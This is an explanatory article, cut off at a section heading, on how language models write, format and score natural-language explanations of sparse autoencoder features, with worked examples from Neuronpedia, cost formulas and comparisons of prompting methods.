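# Natural-language explanations of sparse autoencoder features: writing, rewording and checking them

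## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and why it is described in words

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few components, called features, from a very large set. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, errors in computer code or a particular bridge. But an SAE outputs only numbers, so someone has to work out what each feature responds to and put it into words. An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers mostly use language models to do this. One model writes a short explanation of each feature, and another tests that explanation against text. This is called automated interpretability, or autointerp. People use the explanations to search for features, to choose which ones to manipulate, and to compare one SAE with another.

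### Why single neurons were hard to name

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector and written x below. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still often study. It depends on both the token and the text before it, so "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

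The obvious thing to name, a single neuron (one of the units that compute these numbers), can have several unrelated meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and no short description covers it except a list.

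The usual explanation for why one neuron can have several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts occur in any one piece of text. Bricken and colleagues also give a small calculation in which a neuron acquires two meanings without superposition. Their model has one on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average prediction loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because training lowers the loss, it favours the neuron that fires on both A and B, even though that neuron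 is harder to name.

### Encoder, decoder and training loss

An SAE leaves the neurons as they are and looks for the combinations. It has two halves. The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one entry per feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. The entry z_i is the activation of feature i on that token, and zero means the feature is silent. Column i of W_dec, written d_i, is the feature's decoder direction: the pattern that the feature adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation. The second equation is therefore the same as

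$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The number λ sets how heavily training weighs sparsity against accuracy. Suppose, for example, that x has two entries and equals (3, 4), the biases are zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of 3 and 4 on the first two features rebuild x exactly, and so does an activation of 5 on the third feature alone. The error is zero either way, but the penalty is 7λ with the first two features and 5λ with the third, so training pushes towards using the third alone.

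*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the sparsity penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions, without changing its output. Another common design, described alongside the penalty version in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each token. Neither version includes a term for meaning. Researchers found afterwards that features often line up with a recognisable concept, but this need not hold for every feature.

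Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% was not captured by any feature. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves some 12 million that did. A person who spent a minute on each of those would need 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years, to read through them.

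### What the numbers show before anyone writes a description

Anyone with the model, its SAE and a large body of text can record each feature's activation on every token. Nearly all the values are zero. Sorting the rest shows which texts activate a feature most strongly, and these often suggest what the feature represents. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

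The decoder direction is available without any text. Features whose directions lie close together tend to have related meanings. For example, the same team found features for two other San Francisco landmarks, Alcatraz and the Presidio, near the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

From the direction one can also compute which output tokens the feature makes likelier. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, normalise the decoder direction as the model normalises its final activity, then multiply by the unembedding matrix W_U, the matrix with which the model computes its logits:

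$$\ell_i = \mathrm{FinalNorm}(d_i)\, W_U$$

The result has one score per vocabulary token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the feature's top logits. The calculation covers only the feature's direct effect on the output and leaves out its effects through later layers. For most features, the top logits also don't suggest a name. Liu and Deng tested whether the top tokens form a coherent cluster, such as variants of one word. Averaged across layers, about 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B, two open models from Google. These percentages are rough because Liu and Deng chose the cutoffs themselves.

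### From activations to a tested explanation

The standard procedure starts from the activation records. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) describe its core as two language models. The explainer writes a description of the feature, and the scorer uses that description to predict the feature's activations on held-out text, which the explainer did not see.

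*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes one version of this process. The researchers collected feature activations over ten million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the tokens on which the feature fired marked. One feature fired in passages containing "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its explanation began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". The scorer then received the explanation and new passages without their activations. In the paper's illustration, it judged that three passages matched the explanation, including "We needed to go back-to", and that two did not, one about a baritone and one about students. Writing the explanations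 this way cost about $200 per million features.

Fresh passages matter because an explainer can easily write a sentence that fits the 40 examples it saw but fails on new ones. In some tests the scorer predicts the activation strength at every token, and in others it only picks out the passages where the feature fires. The explanation's score comes from comparing these predictions with the real activations.

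A person or another model may reword the explanation, for instance to shorten it into a label for a diagram. If this happens after scoring, the score applies to the old wording.

### A feature page on Neuronpedia

Most people find these explanations on Neuronpedia, a public database created by Johnny Lin. It holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of the explanation or by running their own text through a model. According to the site's guide, *SAE Features*, a feature page shows statistics, top activations, top logits and explanations, some with scores. Users can vote on explanations, add their own, and test the feature on any text.

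Feature 4187 is one of 16,384 in an SAE for layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, near the end of the model. Neuronpedia lists three explanations for it, each from a different language model: "references to the city of San Francisco", "Followed by location names", and "San Francisco, Jose, Juan, Diego". The feature fires on 0.087% of tokens. The page draws on 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens in total. If the percentage refers to those passages, the feature fires about 4,100 times in them.

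Its top logit is "Francisco", with "Diego" and "Franciscan" close behind, but the list also includes the fragments "ctum", "Disk", "born" and "ibel". After "San", these form "sanctum", "SanDisk", "Sanborn" and "Sanibel". The feature seems to promote whatever can follow "San", and California cities are the most common case. This reading is tentative because the list also includes "zzleHttp", a piece of computer code that fits no pattern but scores nearly as high as the rest.

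The explanations on Neuronpedia's pages for features 2543 and 12677, which come from neighbouring layers, also mention San Francisco.

| Feature | Explanations | Among its top logits | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, no. 2543 | "references to the city of San Francisco"; "'San' followed by a name"; "names starting with San" | San, san, Diego, SAN, Francisco | 0.062% of tokens |
| Layer 23, no. 12677 | "mentions of geographical locations or landmarks"; "references to San Francisco and its landmarks or neighborhoods" | SF, Bay, Chronicle, Daly, Oakland | 0.228% of tokens |
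| Layer 24, no. 4187 | "references to the city of San Francisco"; "Followed by location names"; "San Francisco, Jose, Juan, Diego" | Francisco, ctum, Diego, Franciscan, Disk | 0.087% of tokens |

GPT-4o mini wrote the same explanation for features 2543 and 4187, and judging by the top logits, it is too narrow for both. The feature that does seem to be about San Francisco, with top logits related to the *Chronicle*, Daly City and Oakland, got "mentions of geographical locations or landmarks" from the same explainer, which is broad enough to include Paris. These examples show that a reader can tell little about a feature from its explanation alone. They don't settle which explanation is right, because top logits are evidence about a feature's output and only indirectly about the text that activates it.

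### Interpretable, accurate, readable

An explanation may be poor because of the feature it describes. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, and some features may not meet that standard. Others may be understandable but hard to describe briefly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether people could recognise what a feature responds to without reading an explanation. They served as the judges themselves, looking at five passages at a time, four that activated a feature and one that didn't, and trying to pick the one that didn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Over 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, they were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. They know what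 features tend to look like, so other readers might do worse. Still, people can evidently recognise what many features respond to without an explanation, so a bad explanation is weak evidence that a feature has no clear meaning.

Checking an explanation means testing whether the description fits the text where the feature fires, and whether the feature fires on text that fits the description. Bricken and colleagues checked both for a feature they took to stand for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% at the faintest activations to 98% at activations above 5. The match was looser on the second check. In a handful of random examples, the feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired there instead. "Arabic script" therefore explains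 the strong activations well but the rest only partly. The second check is also harder to run at scale. Templeton and colleagues report difficulty with it, partly because it is hard to produce text about a concept without biasing the sample.

A reader can judge how easy an explanation is to read without seeing any activations, but choosing a wording for its style can change what the explanation claims about the feature. For feature 6548 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia lists "references to density in various contexts", the single word "density" with quotation marks included, and "density of things". The one-word version is the quickest to read, and "in various contexts" adds nothing to the first. But the quotation marks suggest that the feature responds to the word itself, while "density of things" suggests that it responds to the quantity, which a text can discuss without using the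 word.

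## Writing an explanation from the texts that activate the feature

Researchers first used language models to explain single neurons from the texts that activate them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 as the explainer, and the company released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of these explanations scored poorly. Researchers have since applied the method to SAE features and changed many of its details. These details matter because the explainer can't inspect the feature and has only the excerpts and instructions in its prompt. If those give a one-sided picture of the feature, the explanation will be one-sided too.

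### Collecting the activations

Researchers first record the features' nonzero activations on a large body of text, the corpus. Paulo and colleagues split their ten million tokens into passages of 256 tokens. One of their SAEs, for Google's Gemma 2 9B, has about 131,000 features, so a complete table of activations would have 1.3 trillion entries. But fewer than 60 features are active on a token, so there are at most 600 million nonzero values to store.

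The corpus limits which features anyone can explain. In that SAE, 15% of the features never fired in the ten million tokens, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. With text from the Pile, a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired, even in short passages. A feature that seems dead may therefore fire on other text or in longer passages.

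The next step is to extract short excerpts around the active tokens. A language model reads from left to right, so a feature's activation can't depend on later text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) accordingly uses excerpts that end at the active token, with up to 32 tokens before it. Later text may still help the explainer, perhaps because it shows what the model had to predict. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tested excerpts with 0, 10, 100 or 250 characters after the active token, and 100 gave slightly better scores than the other lengths.

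### Token lists and marked excerpts

The explainer also needs to see which tokens activated the feature. Bills and colleagues wrote each excerpt as a list, with one token per line and its activation beside it on a scale from 0 to 10. They then repeated the list without the zeros. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reproduces their prompt. Paulo and colleagues instead keep the excerpt as running text and put delimiters around the active tokens. One of their excerpts would look like this as a token list:

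```
and    0
he     0
was    0
over   5
the    6
moon   9
to     0
find   0

Same activations, but with all zeros filtered out:
over   5
the    6
moon   9
```

In their own format the excerpt takes one line, and a second line gives the values 5, 6 and 9 for the three marked tokens:

```
and he was <<over the moon>> to find
```

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared a token-list prompt with a marked-excerpt prompt, using GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. Five excerpts in list form took 457 tokens on average, or about 91 each. Twenty marked excerpts, without the activation values, took 524 tokens, or about 26 each. Explanations written from the marked excerpts also scored higher on detection, where the scorer picks out the texts that activate the feature and 0.5 is chance. They averaged 0.86 for GPT-2 features, against 0.79 for explanations written from the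 lists. The gap was 0.08 on both Gemma SAEs tested.

The two prompts also differed in their instructions and in the number of excerpts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. Still, the marked excerpts scored higher with a similar number of tokens. On a subset of the GPT-2 features, replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o in both roles raised the score for the lists to 0.83 and left the score for the marked excerpts at 0.86, so the format may matter less with better models.

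Delimiters alone don't show how strongly each token activated the feature, so Paulo and colleagues added the activation values after each excerpt. This raised the median detection score only from 0.73 to 0.74.

Which tokens get delimiters may matter more. Some features activate weakly on many tokens in an excerpt, and marking all of them would make the important ones hard to pick out. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, described a way to avoid this by marking only the tokens whose activation is above a chosen share of the excerpt's strongest activation. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the cutoff is 10% of the feature's maximum activation over all texts.

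An example in *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a weakly activating word can end up in an explanation. The explainer received 15 excerpts with the activation printed beside each marked token. Nearly all the marked words were "round" or "circular", with activations between 40.75 and 55.5. "Cylindrical" appeared once, at 16.75, in an excerpt that qualified only because "circular" came a few words later. Yet the explanation was "words describing round or circular shapes including round circular rounded and cylindrical", which doesn't indicate that "cylindrical" activated the feature only weakly. A cutoff at half the maximum activation would have left "cylindrical" unmarked.

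### The strongest excerpts or a sample of the whole range

A feature may fire in thousands of places, but the explainer is given a few dozen excerpts at most. The simplest choice is to use the excerpts that activate the feature most strongly. Jin and colleagues do this, and so does *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), where GPT-5 labels each feature from the 15 model responses that activate it most. Van der Ben and colleagues instead draw ten excerpts at random from the top hundred.

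The strongest excerpts tend to resemble one another more than the rest do, so an explanation based on them can be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B whose strongest excerpts contain "buffer" and its variants, as in "buffer zone". The explanation generated from these excerpts described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Excerpts from the whole range of activation also include "buffet", "Buffy", "rebuffs" and the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon. The explanation generated from a sample of the whole range still described separation but added "buff, buffs, or Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The simplest reading seems to be that the feature mostly responds to the letters "buff", whatever the word means, but neither explanation includes this.

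A sample of the whole range can fail in the opposite way. Another feature, from layer 32, fires most strongly on text about food, often leftovers. The explainer wrote a wordy but usable description from the strongest excerpts, which scored 0.89 on detection. When given the broader sample, it wrote that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". This fits a great deal of English, and it scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

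The likely cause is that excerpts with faint activations often fit a feature's main pattern only loosely. For the Arabic-script feature described earlier, Arabic made up just 25% of the tokens at the faintest activations. If an explainer tries to cover both these excerpts and the clear ones, its explanation may have to be so general that it includes nothing specific.

Some researchers rank the activating excerpts by strength, divide them into equal groups and take the same number from each. Because the groups are the same size, this gives roughly the same mix of strong and faint excerpts as a random sample, with less variation from one sample to the next. Paulo and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. The median detection score was 0.74 for both, against 0.72 for the strongest excerpts alone. On fuzzing, where the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the right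 ones, the scores were 0.76 for random samples, 0.77 for equal groups and 0.73 for the strongest excerpts.

This advantage comes partly from the test itself. Paulo and colleagues took their test excerpts from all ten deciles of the ranking, and an explainer given the same mix should do better on them, as EleutherAI had pointed out. Explanations written from the strongest excerpts were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but missed more of the weak activations. Such explanations may well be the better choice for learning what a feature is mainly about, but predicting every activation requires the broader sample.

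Several recent projects combine the strongest excerpts with excerpts from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows the explainer up to ten of the strongest excerpts and five from each quarter of the range, up to 30 in all. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* groups the excerpts by activation strength before showing them, so the explainer can identify which are typical of strong activations and give the weaker ones less weight.

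### Number and length of excerpts, and the choice of explainer

Paulo and colleagues tested the main settings on more than 500 features, scoring each explanation on 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. They usually showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives median scores.

| What varied | Setting | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An explanation chosen at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |
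| Number of excerpts | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| | 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| | 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Length of excerpts | 16 tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| | 32 tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | 64 tokens | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Explainer | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | A person (100 features) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning before the answer | No | 0.76 | 0.74 |
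| | Yes | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the differences between features. With the usual settings, the middle half of the features scored between 0.63 and 0.85 on detection. Using more excerpts helped, up to about 40. Longer excerpts lowered the detection score, perhaps because they contain more text unrelated to the feature. But if a feature depends on something a hundred tokens back, a 32-token excerpt leaves out the cause, and an average score can hide this problem. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to miss such features and left them for later work.

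The larger Llama model wrote clearly better explanations than the smaller one, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the human did no better than the larger Llama. The human did score higher on simulation, where the scorer predicts the activation at every token (0.36 against 0.29 for Llama 3.1 70B). So the lack of improvement beyond the larger Llama may partly be because some tests don't give more exact explanations a higher score. Paulo and colleagues also note that they had tuned their prompts for Llama. All these models date from 2024.

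For the reasoning test, the explainer listed a few of the marked words and then described what the excerpts shared before writing its explanation. This took much longer and didn't help. In earlier tests, EleutherAI found that Llama 3 70B tended to overthink and pick up irrelevant details, which made its explanations vaguer.

The worked example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt may encourage this. It gives three excerpts containing idioms, including "over the moon" and "more than meets the eye". The model answer identifies the idioms, checks for anything missed, and ends with "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Three excerpts are weak evidence that the feature is limited to positive sentiment, and if it isn't, the explanation is too narrow. Reasoning may work better with newer explainers. *Glyph* (2026), which applies SAEs to clinical data, has the explainer reason before writing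 a one-sentence summary.

### Instructions in the prompt

Many of the instructions limit the explanation's length. Jin and colleagues want an explanation "limited to 30 words or less". *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* sets the limit at 20 words, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* specifies one sentence and cuts the answer off at 120 tokens. Bills and colleagues also ask for a single sentence and add "Don't list examples of words", which pushes the explainer to name what the words have in common.

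They also wrote the beginning of the answer for GPT-4 to finish: "the main thing the neuron does is to find". In Boggust and colleagues' comparison, the token-list prompt had a similar opening, and its explanations had a median length of 55 characters. The median was 139 characters for the marked-excerpt prompt, which asked the explainer to describe what the examples had in common. The fixed opening may not be the only reason for the difference. It also presupposes that there is one main thing, which could lead the explainer to leave out a meaning when a feature has two unrelated ones.

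Paulo and colleagues ask for an interpretation that "thoroughly encapsulates possible patterns" and is also "short and concise". It is hard to meet both aims, and many of their published explanations are long and full of qualifications. One begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" and goes on to mention identity, community and competition. It scored 0.57 on fuzzing, so the additions did little to identify the right tokens.

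Jin and colleagues tell the explainer not to be "overly specific or overly broad". This is hard to follow when the prompt contains only activating excerpts, because they don't show where the feature stops firing. Their instruction to "pay attention to things like capitalization and punctuation if relevant" is easier to follow. A feature that fires on "The" at the start of a sentence has no topic, and an explainer that looks only for topics may invent one. The sample explanations in the same prompt also help, because they include "the word 'knows' in rhetorical questions" and "the substring 'Ent' at the start of words" as well as a topic, government economic policy.

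Few prompts make it easy for the explainer to report that it found no clear pattern. Van der Ben and colleagues include the line "If the pattern is unclear, say so honestly" in theirs. Without this line, an explainer is likely to offer a pattern even when there is none, and a reader can't tell from the wording that it was a guess. Paulo and colleagues use a milder instruction: "If the examples are uninformative, you don't need to mention them." This lets the explainer ignore stray activations, but also excerpts that contradict its explanation.

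### Silent excerpts for contrast

When the prompt contains only activating excerpts, the explanation could be anything they share, even something common to every text in the corpus. One remedy is to add excerpts in which the feature does not activate. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, do this when they relabel features. They use an SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to describe large collections of text. The SAE came with explanations for 61,521 features, but some were poor. When they compare two collections, they have a language model write new explanations for the 200 features that differ most in frequency.

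For each feature, the explainer gets ten texts that activate it, with every token where the activation is above zero marked, and ten texts that don't. It has to find the most specific property that is present in the first group "but absent in the NEGATIVE samples". The prompt also includes instructions to look at the words before the marked tokens and to ignore any mark on the token that ends a text, because that token has no meaning of its own. The explainer gives its answer in several lengths, the shortest of which is a short label.

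Contrasting examples are most obviously useful when all the texts are similar. If a corpus contains only hospital records, "patients receiving medical care" fits the activating records of every feature. *Glyph* therefore gives the explainer 20 patient samples with high activations and 20 at or near zero, and calls this contrast essential for finding what is specific to the feature. The radiology study also used equal numbers of each, 50 samples in all.

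In a general corpus, randomly chosen silent texts help less. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Ten random silent texts will probably not contain "stop", so they can't show that "the word 'stop'" is too broad an explanation. Similarly, in all 15 excerpts for Jin and colleagues' feature, the marked words describe a shape, so the prompt doesn't show whether the feature also fires on "a round of golf". A silent text about golf would help to settle this, but searching for such near misses is a separate step, usually taken once there is an explanation to test.

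### Extracting the explanation from the answer

The explainer may write more than the explanation, especially if it reasons first, so a program has to extract the explanation from its answer. Paulo and colleagues require the explanation on the last line, after a fixed tag. Jiang and colleagues ask for explanations of different lengths, each in its own named field in JSON, a data format that programs can read.

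This step can fail without anyone noticing. Neuronpedia's page for feature 19706, in layer 15 of Qwen3.5-4B, has several thousand characters of working notes where the explanation should be. In them, the explainer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, goes through the marked words, proposes candidates such as "technical keywords and identifiers", counts the words in each, and rejects them. The text breaks off at "Okay, let's re", probably because the answer reached its maximum length. Another Neuronpedia entry repeats the material from the prompt several times and then also turns into unfinished reasoning.

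These cases are easy to spot by eye, but there are millions of explanations, too many for people to read. A program could catch most of them by rejecting any answer that lacks the final tag or is far too long, and then prompting the explainer again. If the program stores every answer it receives, the notes become searchable too, and a search for "keywords" could return feature 19706 because of a candidate that the explainer wrote down and then rejected.

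### The cost of explaining every feature

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving came from cheaper scoring. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing the explanations cost about $3,400 per million features. Scoring them cost another $2,540 by detection or fuzzing, but $96,000 by simulation.

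Boggust and colleagues give a more recent breakdown, from October 2025, for the writing alone:

$$c = p\,(n_1 + n_2) + q\,n_3$$

Here c is the cost of explaining one feature, p is the price of an input token and q is the price of an output token. The instructions and worked examples take up n₁ tokens, the feature's excerpts n₂, and the answer n₃. For marked excerpts, these counts were 483, 524 and 30. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so c was $0.000169, or $169 per million features. With GPT-4o, the same work cost about $2,800 per million features.

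By the same formula, adding ten excerpts of the same length in which the feature doesn't fire would cost about $40 more per million features at GPT-4o mini's prices. Reasoning is more expensive because output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, so 500 tokens would add $300. At the basic rate, explaining the roughly 12 million features that fired in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE would cost only about $2,000, not including scoring the explanations or running the corpus through the model.

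## Writing an explanation from the feature's direction or its effect on the output

An explanation written from activating texts describes what makes a feature fire but not what the feature does to the model's output, and the two can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war in the output. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes war as a metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

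A description of what activates a feature is more useful for finding texts that activate it, while a description of the feature's effect on the output is more useful for steering the model, which means raising or lowering the feature's activation by hand to change that output.

### Explanations from output tokens

A feature's top logits, the tokens it makes more likely, are the evidence of its effects that takes the least compute to obtain. Scoring every token in the vocabulary takes a single matrix multiplication. EleutherAI was already computing top logits in 2024 to improve explanations written from excerpts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made them the basis of a separate method, VocabProj, in which GPT-4o mini writes the explanation from only the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.

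A second method, TokenChange, runs the model and so also captures the feature's effects through later layers. The researchers take 32 random passages of 32 tokens and run each one twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation held at a high value. For each token t in the vocabulary, they average the change in its logit over all N = 1,024 positions:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( \ell'_{n,t} - \ell_{n,t} \right)$$

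Here ℓ is the normal logit and ℓ′ is the logit with the feature amplified. The explainer then describes the feature from the 20 tokens at each end of the list. Both methods can only describe what vocabulary tokens can express, so they are likely to describe a feature poorly if it tracks something like a word's position in the text.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare these descriptions with ones written from activating texts. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used a description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature fired more strongly, on average, on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then repeated this with each of two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts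 matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

The results covered thousands of features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small. Descriptions written from activating texts did better on the input test, and those written from output tokens did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all three kinds of evidence did better still, and for Gemma 2 the combinations beat the best single method by 6–10% on both tests.

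The results also depended on how the researchers combined the evidence. Giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once generally worked best on the input test, while placing the three finished descriptions side by side worked best on the output test. Having a language model summarise the three descriptions as one text did worse on everything.

Even the best combinations passed the output test for only about 66% of features in SAEs trained on the full activation vector, and for 45–50% in SAEs trained on what a single layer's neurons add to it. The input test is lenient, because a description passes no matter how small the difference in activation is.

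The researchers then compared two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma 2 features, one from activating texts and one from VocabProj. They chose features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had descriptions with no clear connection.

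### Features thought to be dead

Output tokens are available even for a feature that has never fired, so they can be used to guess what might activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B for which Neuronpedia had no activations. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the output descriptions, and a program made 1,450 short sequences by combining the output tokens at random. Of the features in the full-vector SAEs, 62% fired on at least one of these prompts, but only 9% of those in the single-layer SAEs did.

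Many features that seem dead can therefore fire. But the sentences activated only 12% of the revived features, while 73% fired on a two-token prompt made of the start-of-text marker and one token from the list. Such a prompt is unlike ordinary text, and with 1,600 attempts per feature, some may have fired for reasons unrelated to their descriptions. The experiment is better evidence that these features are not dead than it is for any particular description of what they mean.

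### What the weights show about each side

VocabProj also worked less well in early layers than in later ones. Liu and Deng offer a likely reason. They treat a feature as a pair of directions, one that the encoder reads and one that the decoder writes, and compare both with the model's vocabulary. For the reading side, they multiply the feature's encoder direction e_i by the embedding matrix W_E, which holds the vector with which the model represents each input token:

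$$r_i = e_i\, W_E^{\top}$$

High scores in r_i indicate tokens that tend to activate the feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early-layer features have a coherent list of input tokens, and almost none have a coherent list of output tokens. Coherent input lists become rare after the first third of the model. Coherent output lists become more common, and more than half of the features in the last layer have one. But in the Gemma 2 models, which use the same matrix for input and output tokens, both kinds of list are most often coherent near the beginning and the end.

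A coherent output list seems to reflect a real effect. Liu and Deng set features with coherent lists to zero on the texts that activated them most, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. They compared each of these features with one from the same layer that fired at the same position but had no coherent list. The feature with the coherent list had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for features with coherent lists, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

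Some features may have no useful token list because they act mainly through attention, which determines how strongly each position in a text draws on earlier ones. A feature can change which earlier tokens its own position draws on, or how strongly later positions draw on that position. An explainer that sees only output tokens or only activating texts has no evidence of these effects.

### Asking a model what the direction means

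One can also insert the feature's direction into a language model and ask the model what it means. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, tried this with Gemma 2B, using the model's own features. They asked for the meaning of the word "X", replaced the activity at "X" in an early layer with the feature's decoder direction, and let the model complete the definition. This required no further training and no texts that activate the feature.

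The difficulty was choosing how strong to make the inserted direction. If it was too weak, the model gave a range of contradictory meanings, presumably because it had to invent them. If it was too strong, the answers became generic. One defined "X" as little more than a word or phrase that refers to a particular thing. The best strength varied between features, so the researchers generated 32 explanations per feature at different strengths. They ranked these by how well the model's later activity still matched the direction and how certain its prediction was for the first word of the answer.

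Llama 70B compared the results with Neuronpedia's explanations and marked them as agreeing for about 51% of features using all 32 candidates, and about 54% using the top three. The researchers then read 100 of the cases it had marked as disagreements and judged each one twice, once leniently and once strictly.

| Verdict on the 100 features | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is right | 33 | 20 |
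| Only Neuronpedia's explanation is right | 9 | 21 |
| Both are right | 30 | 29 |
| Both are right, but the good self-explanation is outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The feature is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Self-explanation clearly beat Neuronpedia's explanations by the lenient standard and tied with them by the strict one. Neuronpedia's explanations were also a weak baseline, because at the time GPT-3.5 wrote them from only a few examples.

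Much of the difference between the columns comes from features tied to a particular word. One feature fires most strongly on "compile" and weakly on some synonyms. Neuronpedia's explanation correctly named the word, while the self-explanation gave its broader meaning. Another feature fires on words that start with "Char". The model produced definitions that fit "charity" or "charming", and a reader could hardly guess the pattern from them. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times sometimes recovered the letters. Definitions therefore work poorly for features that respond to spelling or grammar, even when the model has picked up the right signal.

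### Training a model to read directions

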